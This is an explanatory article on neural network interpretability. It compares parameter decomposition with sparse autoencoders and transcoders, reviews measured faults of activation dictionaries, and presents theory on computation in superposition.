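# Parameter decomposition as an alternative to activation dictionaries in neural network interpretability

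## What interpretability researchers decompose: activations and parameters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A modern network is too large to understand as a whole, so researchers split it into parts, but they disagree about which parts to use. Most recent work uses directions in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a given input. Parameter decomposition instead uses pieces of the network's parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025, and a stochastic version followed that June. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then introduced an adversarial version and applied it to a small language model with 67 million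 parameters.

### Weights, activations and attention

A very small layer shows the difference between activations and parameters. It has two inputs, three neurons and two outputs. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its input weights and adds the results. If the sum is negative, the neuron's activation is zero; otherwise, the activation is the sum itself (this rule is the ReLU function). For each output, the layer then multiplies each activation by that neuron's weight for the output and adds the results.

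| Neuron | Input weights | Sum for input (2, 1) | Activation | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, −3 | −1 | 0 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0, −1 |

For the input (2, 1), the output is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (4, 1) + 3 × (0, −1) = (2, −3). For the input (1, −1), the activations are 1, 4 and 0, and the output is (17, 4). The twelve weights are the same for both inputs. Neuron B contributes nearly all of the second output but nothing to the first, so setting its four weights to zero would not change the output for (2, 1).

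Most language models are transformers, which alternate many such layers (called MLPs, for "multilayer perceptrons") with attention layers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. The small layer above would take (2, 1) from the stream, add (2, −3) and leave (4, −2) for the next layer.

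An MLP works on one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens, using four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the residual stream at the current token into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each token so far into a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key is a score. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so scores of 2 and 0 become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The value matrix turns the stream at each token so far into a value vector. The layer averages the value vectors, weighted by their shares, and the output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. The query and key matrices thus determine which tokens the layer takes information from, and the other two determine what information it moves. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, and it adds their outputs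 together.

### Why neurons, heads and layers often fail as units

The architecture already supplies some candidate parts, such as neurons. Neurons are sometimes useful units of analysis. For example, certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active.

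Heads and layers are coarser still. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reject them as units because each plays many unrelated roles across different texts. A head can also be too small a unit. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one head puts most of its attention, on average, on the previous token, and that several other heads in the same layer also put a good deal of attention there. Studying only the first head would therefore miss part of the behaviour.

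The main explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", and the working assumption is that the network represents it as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

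Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as each neighbour at strength 0.31, the cosine of that angle. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features seldom occur together and because a non-linear step such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of it. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues noted in the 2021 framework that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and that all the layers share that one stream, so real models can use the extra room.

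Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, so that their neurons could be read directly, but the neurons stayed mixed. They attribute this to cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to reduce. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token for four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model can give that kind's token a probability of 1, but it must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other kinds, and its loss is about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

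### Activation dictionaries

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, researchers can try to learn the directions from data. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train after the language model is finished. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. It takes the vector *x* of 512 activations and computes

latents = ReLU(E(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

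reconstruction = D · latents + *c*

where E and D are matrices and *b* and *c* are offsets. Each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in activation space. Training minimises

‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to *x*. The L1 penalty on the latents pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, a wide autoencoder could copy *x* in many uninformative ways. Many papers also call the latents "features", but a latent learned by the autoencoder may not match a feature that the language model uses.

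Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They wrote that "scale really matters" for the training data, because more of it made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. The technique can also be used beyond MLP neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) covers autoencoders for the residual stream and attention layers.

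A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations but not the computation that produced them. To trace how one latent affects another across an MLP, a researcher has to go through the MLP's neurons, and a connection that holds on one input may not hold on another. To address this, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used per-layer transcoders. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, latents and sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its error term is ‖MLP(*x*) − transcoder(*x*)‖². It can then replace the MLP. A latent's direct effect on one in a later layer is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes with the direction the later latent reads. That dot product is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues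 used the same idea to find, from the weights alone, which tokens would most activate one latent in GPT-2 small, and got pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

Ameisen and colleagues went further with the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer five draws on latents from layers one to five. The loss is the sum of the squared errors across all layers plus a sparsity penalty on all latents. They trained versions with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the largest version replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The match improved as the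 dictionaries grew. The method traces what the attention heads moved but does not explain why they attended where they did.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of elements active on one input, averaged over many inputs. Comparing L0 between methods takes some care when their elements differ. A cross-layer latent can write to many layers, while a per-layer latent writes to one. In parameter decomposition, an element belongs to a single weight matrix, and each MLP has two weight matrices.

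### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition rewrites each of a network's own weight matrices as a sum of simpler matrices. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector *v* and outputs a second fixed vector *u*, scaled by the result.

The input weights of the small layer above form a matrix with three rows and two columns. It is the sum of a piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 1, 1) and a piece that reads (0, 1) and writes (0, −3, 1). It is also the sum of a piece that reads (1, 1) and writes (0.5, −1, 1) and a piece that reads (1, −1) and writes (0.5, 2, 0). On the input (1, −1), the first split needs both of its pieces. The second needs only one, because the dot product of (1, 1) with (1, −1) is zero. Since both splits add up to the same matrix, the reason to prefer one has to come from the inputs. Parameter decomposition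 looks for splits in which each input needs few pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use across their model, and an average token needed 205 of them.

Earlier researchers had also studied weights, either individually or with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the attribution-based method, points to two limits of singular value decomposition for finding mechanisms, the parts of a network that each carry out one piece of its computation. It cannot find mechanisms in superposition, because its pieces respond to mutually perpendicular directions and cannot outnumber the matrix's dimensions. It also handles only one layer at a time, and a mechanism may span several.

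Researchers test whether a piece is necessary for processing an input by ablating it, which means removing it wholly or partly, and running the network again. They compare the old and new probabilities for the next token with the KL divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is the original probability and *q* the new one. It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. If an ablation turned a 90–10 split between two tokens into 50–50, the KL divergence would be about 0.37.

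### One fact, two units

When a model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", its residual stream probably contains a direction for Paris, and a good activation dictionary would have a latent for that direction. The same latent would also be active after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on a travel article about the city. A researcher can therefore infer from the active latent that the model is representing Paris, but not which computation produced the representation.

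The same fact can also be studied in the network's weights. Some weights respond to "France" together with "capital" and write the Paris direction into the stream; later weights turn that direction into a high probability for the word. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from the company where the adversarial method's main developers work, uses this fact to explain the aim. Deleting the weights that encode the fact should not change the output on an unrelated prompt. A transcoder falls between activation and parameter decomposition. One of its latents might read "capital of France" and write "Paris", but it would use newly trained weights that imitate the network's own. The example assumes that a real model keeps such a fact in weights that can be cleanly separated from the rest, which the method must demonstrate.

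*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) likewise contrasts recovering a network's algorithms with annotating its representations. These arguments give a reason to look in the weights but don't guarantee that researchers will find mechanisms there.

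*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, gives a fuller argument. Its main concern is that a dictionary can describe the statistics of the activations but miss the features that the model computes with. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will tend to learn four latents, one per object, because one active latent is sparser than two. Detecting this mistake requires looking at what the later weights do, because the activations at that layer don't reveal it. According to the post, most people study activations anyway because there are far fewer of them than weights.

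One reader replied to the post that weights mean nothing on their own, because identical weights could be safe on one problem and dangerous on another, so an analyst must know what the inputs stand for. This is a good objection to reading weights in isolation, but it has less force against parameter decomposition, which runs the network on text to identify which weights each input needs.

Activation dictionaries have grown from thousands of latents to tens of millions, and by some measures they have improved as they grew. Parameter decomposition defines the unit of analysis differently and has so far worked on much smaller models. It is an open question whether progress in interpretability comes from redefining the unit or from training larger versions of existing tools.

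## Measured problems with activation dictionaries, and the replies

Since 2023, researchers have measured several faults in activation dictionaries. Some shrink as dictionaries grow, which is a reason to build larger ones. Others persist or get worse with size, and these are the main reason some researchers looked for another unit of analysis.

### Reconstruction error

Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, though the improvement may have a limit. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Instead of an L1 penalty, they used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on the residual stream at a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced the real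 stream at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure. Setting the whole stream to zero damages the model's performance, and the score is the share of that damage the reconstruction avoids. Gao and colleagues distrust this measure because zeroing the stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute figure, in contrast, can make the reconstruction look worse than it is. A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute.

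Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents and *k*. It fitted much better when it included an error floor that adding latents doesn't lower. At *k* = 128 this floor is about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The value is extrapolated, so it may not be exact. One explanation they offer is that activations contain noise or other structure that sparse directions can't capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

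Newer designs have reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who tested autoencoders on practical tasks, warns that this error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries find things that smaller ones miss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that lowered the smaller dictionary's error carried new information, while one that raised the error duplicated information the dictionary already contained. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 latents had no close match in the smallest dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and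 the smallest dictionary reconstructed text containing that phrase noticeably worse than other text.

The other latents in a larger dictionary mostly overlap with those in a smaller one. A broad latent often breaks into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", which a researcher can easily use together.

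Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a related fault that they named feature absorption. They built artificial data from four perpendicular directions, one appearing on a quarter of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the directions appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one rare direction appear only with the common one, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The common direction's latent stopped firing whenever that rare direction was present, and the rare direction's latent output both directions instead.

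The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose both directions are present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with a unit-length direction halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41. Inputs that contain only the common direction incur a penalty of 1 either way. The absorbed solution is just as accurate and has a lower penalty, so training pushes the dictionary toward it.

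The same thing happens in dictionaries for real models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, one latent seemed to detect words starting with "S" but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent contained only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

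Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure counts only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. A latent used to detect, say, deceptive behaviour could look right on every example a researcher checks and still miss cases that a narrower latent has absorbed.

More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. Changing the training objective has worked better. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries together and require the smallest to reconstruct the activations on its own, so gaps in a general latent's coverage increase the training loss. Absorption has therefore become partly an engineering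 problem. Bushnaq and colleagues later tested parameter decomposition for splitting too.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

If larger dictionaries were converging on a model's true features, their latents should eventually stop splitting into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, treating them as activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

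The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they do not fully account for the Einstein latent. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents in large dictionaries are indivisible. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. They advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

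Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' random initial weights. They then paired up the latents one to one. A latent counted as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

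Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One run on Pythia had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the latent matched to it in the other run was unrelated. Even across nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it. Autoencoders trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues had favoured for their better reconstruction.

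Ghosh and colleagues measured how agreement between dictionaries depends on the amount of training data. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the reference at 5 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will agree in the limit, but only under strong assumptions. One is that all the best solutions contain the same features, and training on more data can't make this true.

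Ghosh and colleagues cite a good reply to the seed results. Gerasimov and others found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur between runs. On this view, dictionaries trained with different seeds capture mostly the same information but divide part of it differently. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know what information a model holds, but less so for someone who wants each latent to be a part of the model, because the division is in doubt.

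### Structure between features

Even a perfect list of what each feature means could leave out how the feature directions are arranged. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from June 2024, points out that superposition explains why the directions are crowded but not why they sit where they do. The directions for the days of the week lie on a circle, in order, and two-dimensional maps of latents put related ones near each other. If superposition were the only influence on these positions, they would be mostly arbitrary.

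Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* replies that straight directions can capture curved structure, though in a complicated way. Each point on a curve activates a moderate number of latents, some of which it shares with other points. In its example of a curve that represents temperature, one latent fires at the cold end and another at the hot end. The latents contain the information, but a researcher has to look at them together to see it. Additional latents could trace the curve more finely without revealing that it is one object.

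Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type of autoencoder tends to detect only concepts that fit its built-in assumptions. They want new designs that account for how concepts are arranged. These would still decompose activations rather than parameters.

### Features of the data or of the model

The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives another example of how a dictionary could miss what a model computes. A layer has one input, *x*, and ten neurons whose activations, combined by the output weights, approximate *x*². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. An autoencoder trained on the activations will find several directions, but probably not that one, because nothing in the activations distinguishes it. One reader who tried the example with principal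 component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, reported similar results.

The post then describes a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions. An autoencoder would find many directions that look somewhat interpretable, since each relates to one of the functions, but later layers would use few of them. Misleading structure in the activations can also come from the data alone. If a model's two inputs always fall on an intricate curve, its activations will trace that curve even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated.

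A transcoder should do better because it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. But each latent still computes only a weighted sum followed by a threshold. A transcoder therefore needs several latents to approximate *x*², and these look like separate features even though the model treats *x*² as a single function. According to the post, transcoders are a step in the right direction but share many of the problems of ordinary autoencoders. A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs on ordinary text while computing them differently, and the two may then disagree on unusual inputs.

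Apollo researchers report that the latents they find depend heavily on which dataset they train the autoencoder on, even when the model is the same. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that features should be a property of the weights that researchers can recognise without the full dataset.

Readers of the Apollo post raised several objections. One was that researchers can check a feature by changing it and watching the output. Apollo agreed that this gives some evidence, but said it can't distinguish the model's own direction from one that merely lies close to it. Another reader argued that it doesn't matter whether a dictionary has a feature for "red" or separate features for "red square" and "red circle", because the effects of the separate features add up to the effect of "red". Apollo answered that the same defence would cover raw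 neurons, since any description can be made to work if the researcher pieces enough together afterwards, and a decomposition is supposed to do that work for the researcher.

Sparsity does not always favour the combined features either. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, separate latents need six active elements and combined ones need nine. The paper makes this point too. It argues that the sparsest description need not be the one the model uses, and that activations alone can't settle which one it uses. It also says that this argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". The examples make a convincing case that this can happen, but they don't show how often it does in language models. Training a larger dictionary on the same activations would not show this either.

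### Practical tests

Some researchers have asked whether dictionaries are useful, leaving aside whether they find true features. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether dictionaries help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They hoped that a classifier built on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data than one built on all the activations.

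The linear classifier on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear classifier trained on the reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoders discarded relevant information.

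The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because the team had used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts ending in brackets, which it then removed. The linear classifier might otherwise have relied on those differences. Even so, Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort to other work. They still expect dictionaries to have uses, but they doubt that autoencoders or transcoders will transform the field any time soon.

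*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in settings chosen to favour dictionaries. Classifiers built on latents beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in the data, a task for which autoencoders had seemed promising.

### What defenders propose

Defenders answer that these tests measure the wrong use of dictionaries. If a researcher already has labelled examples of harmful requests, a supervised classifier is the natural tool. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They see promise in using dictionaries to explore unexplained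 model failures and to suggest hypotheses about labelled text, and they discovered the stray brackets this way. A list of latents need not be unique or complete for that purpose, so differences between seeds do little harm.

Cross-layer transcoders are a more ambitious reply. Ameisen and colleagues use them to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents affected one another and the output on a single prompt. This partly answers the Apollo criticism, since the graphs describe a computation and not just activations. But they describe the computation of a replacement model, whose top prediction often differs from the original model's.

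Another reply is that learning a new set of features may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues at the AI lab Transluce and at Stanford, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough. *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the paper, attributes the result to using the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's outputs, which mix the neurons' contributions together, and to estimating how much each neuron matters with a more accurate method called RelP.

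Neurons avoid several of the problems above. They need no extra training, so there is no reconstruction error, no seed to vary and no dictionary size to choose. They can still be hard to interpret. For example, a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations is just as hard to label when it belongs to a small circuit. But the result gives every alternative, including parameter decomposition, a stronger baseline to beat. A neuron, with its input and output weights, is already a piece of the network's parameters, and finding it takes no extra computation.

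## Theory: how a network can compute more functions than it has neurons

Since 2024, researchers have shown mathematically that a network can perform far more operations than it has neurons, with every neuron contributing to many of them. Individual neurons are therefore not natural units for analyzing such a network. In these constructions, each operation corresponds to a particular set of weights, spread over many neurons and often several layers. This is the main theoretical reason to look for mechanisms among vectors of parameters.

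### From storing features to computing with them

Elhage and colleagues trained a network only to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. A layer in a language model also has to combine features into new ones and output them in a form the next layer can use. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. This relies on the network needing only a few of those functions at once.

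Even for stored features, the width a network needs depends on how the features are read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two sparse features stored in one dimension. If they point in opposite directions, the sign of the activation shows which is present, so a ReLU for each direction recovers both almost perfectly when they rarely occur together. A linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With more features, a linear map that can recover any combination of *k* active ones needs a width of nearly *k*², while methods that search for a sparse solution need a width roughly proportional to *k*. A network's next layer can't run such a search, because it starts with a linear map.

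*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) therefore sets a strict condition for saying that a layer represents a feature. The paper's features are either on (1) or off (0), and each must have a fixed read-off vector whose dot product with the layer's activations is within ε of the feature's value on every input. A threshold that separates "on" from "off" isn't enough, because the gap between them could be smaller than the noise in the next computation.

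### The AND of every pair

The main example is a layer that receives *m* features, at most *s* of them on at once, and computes the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 when *a* and *b* are both on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each weight is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and each neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read off the AND of two features, they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

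Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the layer has 10,000 neurons. Each neuron then reads about 100 of the 1,000 features, and about 100 neurons read any given pair. The average readings are:

| Features on in total | Both features of the pair on | Only one on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

With four features on, a neuron that reads both members of an active pair outputs 1 plus the number of other active features it reads. It has a 10% chance of reading each of the other two, so its average output is 1.2. If only one member of the pair is on, the bias cancels it and the three other active features contribute 0.3 on average. If neither is on, the neuron stays at zero unless it reads at least two of the four active features, which seldom happens. A threshold of about 0.7 would separate the active pairs from the rest. Individual readings vary because the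 wiring is random, but averaging over 100 neurons keeps the variation small. The layer thus uses 10,000 neurons to compute what would otherwise take 499,500.

The method fails when 40 features are on. The readout for a pair whose members are both off is then 3.0, well above the 1.2 for a true pair when only four features are on, so no fixed threshold works in both cases. The errors come from unrelated active features that happen to share neurons with the pair, and sparsity limits how many of these there are.

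Hänni and colleagues' proof sets *p* to log²*m*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of neurons. About log⁴*m* neurons then read any given pair of features, however wide the layer is. The number that also read a given third feature is log⁶*m*/√*d*, which shrinks as the layer widens, and the error shrinks with it. Keeping the error below ε requires on the order of log⁸*m*/ε² neurons, which for large *m* is far fewer than the number of pairs.

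All this assumes that each feature has its own input. In a transformer, the features would arrive in superposition, as overlapping directions in the residual stream. The layer can still use the same wiring if it first reads each feature from that feature's direction, and the two steps combine into a single weight matrix. But every feature in a neuron's subset now adds a small reading error, even when it is off. The theorem for this case requires a width of about √*m*, again up to logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract instead gives *m*^(2/3), which is also the width required by the deep networks described below.

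For 1,000 features, *m*^(2/3) is 100 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about one for every 5,000 pairs. The recipe cannot work for a layer that small, because the probability it prescribes, log²*m*/√*d*, would be about 4.8. Setting *p* to 0.1 would leave more than a third of the pairs without any neuron that reads both features. Raising it to 0.3 would give each pair about nine neurons, but with four features on, the readout for a pair with only one of its features on would average 0.9.

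The logarithms can outweigh the saving entirely. At *m* = 1,000, log⁸*m* is over five million, ten times the number of pairs, even before dividing by ε². The two numbers don't become equal until there are around 10,000 features. A proof needs generous margins that a hand-tuned layer might not, as the 10,000-neuron example suggests, so these figures don't show what a real layer needs. The theorem describes how the required width grows with *m*, but can't be used to predict the width at a given size.

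Hänni and colleagues also proved that all pairwise ANDs can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, so the network doesn't need careful wiring. For a given pair, their read-off vector adds the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. When both features are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the added neurons are more active on average than the subtracted ones. Otherwise, the two groups roughly cancel.

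Training could therefore start from a layer that already contains a rough version of every AND. But a researcher could also find an AND in the activations that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why simple classifiers can detect arbitrary logical combinations of concepts in language models, and they advise caution in judging how many autoencoder latents a model uses. This strengthens Apollo Research's argument that activations alone don't reveal which features later layers rely on.

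### Correcting errors between layers

Each AND layer leaves small errors in its outputs. If the next layer computes from those outputs directly, the errors may grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues solve this with an error-correction layer after each AND layer.

The correction layer assigns each feature a random set of about √(*d*/*s*) neurons, each with a random sign. It reads every feature from the noisy input and adds the value, with the appropriate sign, at each of that feature's neurons. It then uses a few ReLUs to round the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. For example, 3 × (ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − ReLU(*x* − 2/3)) is 0 for *x* below 1/3 and 1 for *x* above 2/3, and adding shifted copies produces the other steps. Rounding removes the noise completely if it is below 1/3 at every neuron. A little error remains because the features' neuron sets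 overlap, but it is smaller than the error in the input.

This requirement explains the construction's capacity. For a fixed *s*, each neuron adds up readings from about *m*/√*d* features, and each reading is off by about 1/√*d*. These errors have random signs, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of readings, to about √*m*/*d*^(3/4). The total stays small if *m* is below about *d*^1.5. A network with layers of width *d* can therefore emulate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5, using two layers for each circuit layer. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a width of 10,000 would be enough for a circuit of width one million. The result covers very deep circuits, as long as few features are on at every step, and it holds for all but a negligible share of inputs.

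If language models correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence of error correction. Rounding also requires features to be either on or off. A continuous quantity such as temperature can take any value in a range, so rounding it would destroy information. Hänni and colleagues list binary features and sparsity among the limits of their model, and say their whole way of looking at the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

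### How many functions a network can compute

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) looked for limits that apply to any construction. They considered an architecture that can compute any list of *m*′ pairwise ANDs, where the parameters alone determine which list it computes.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible lists of ANDs. Two different lists require two different parameter settings, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. Picking one pair out of 499,500 takes about 19 bits, so a list of 1,000 ANDs takes about 19,000. In general, *m*′ ANDs need on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of *n* × *n* weight matrices, then *n* must be at least on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′). Equivalently, *n* neurons can compute at most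 on the order of *n*²/log *n* ANDs. The argument holds for any activation function, and a version of it covers networks that are wrong on some inputs.

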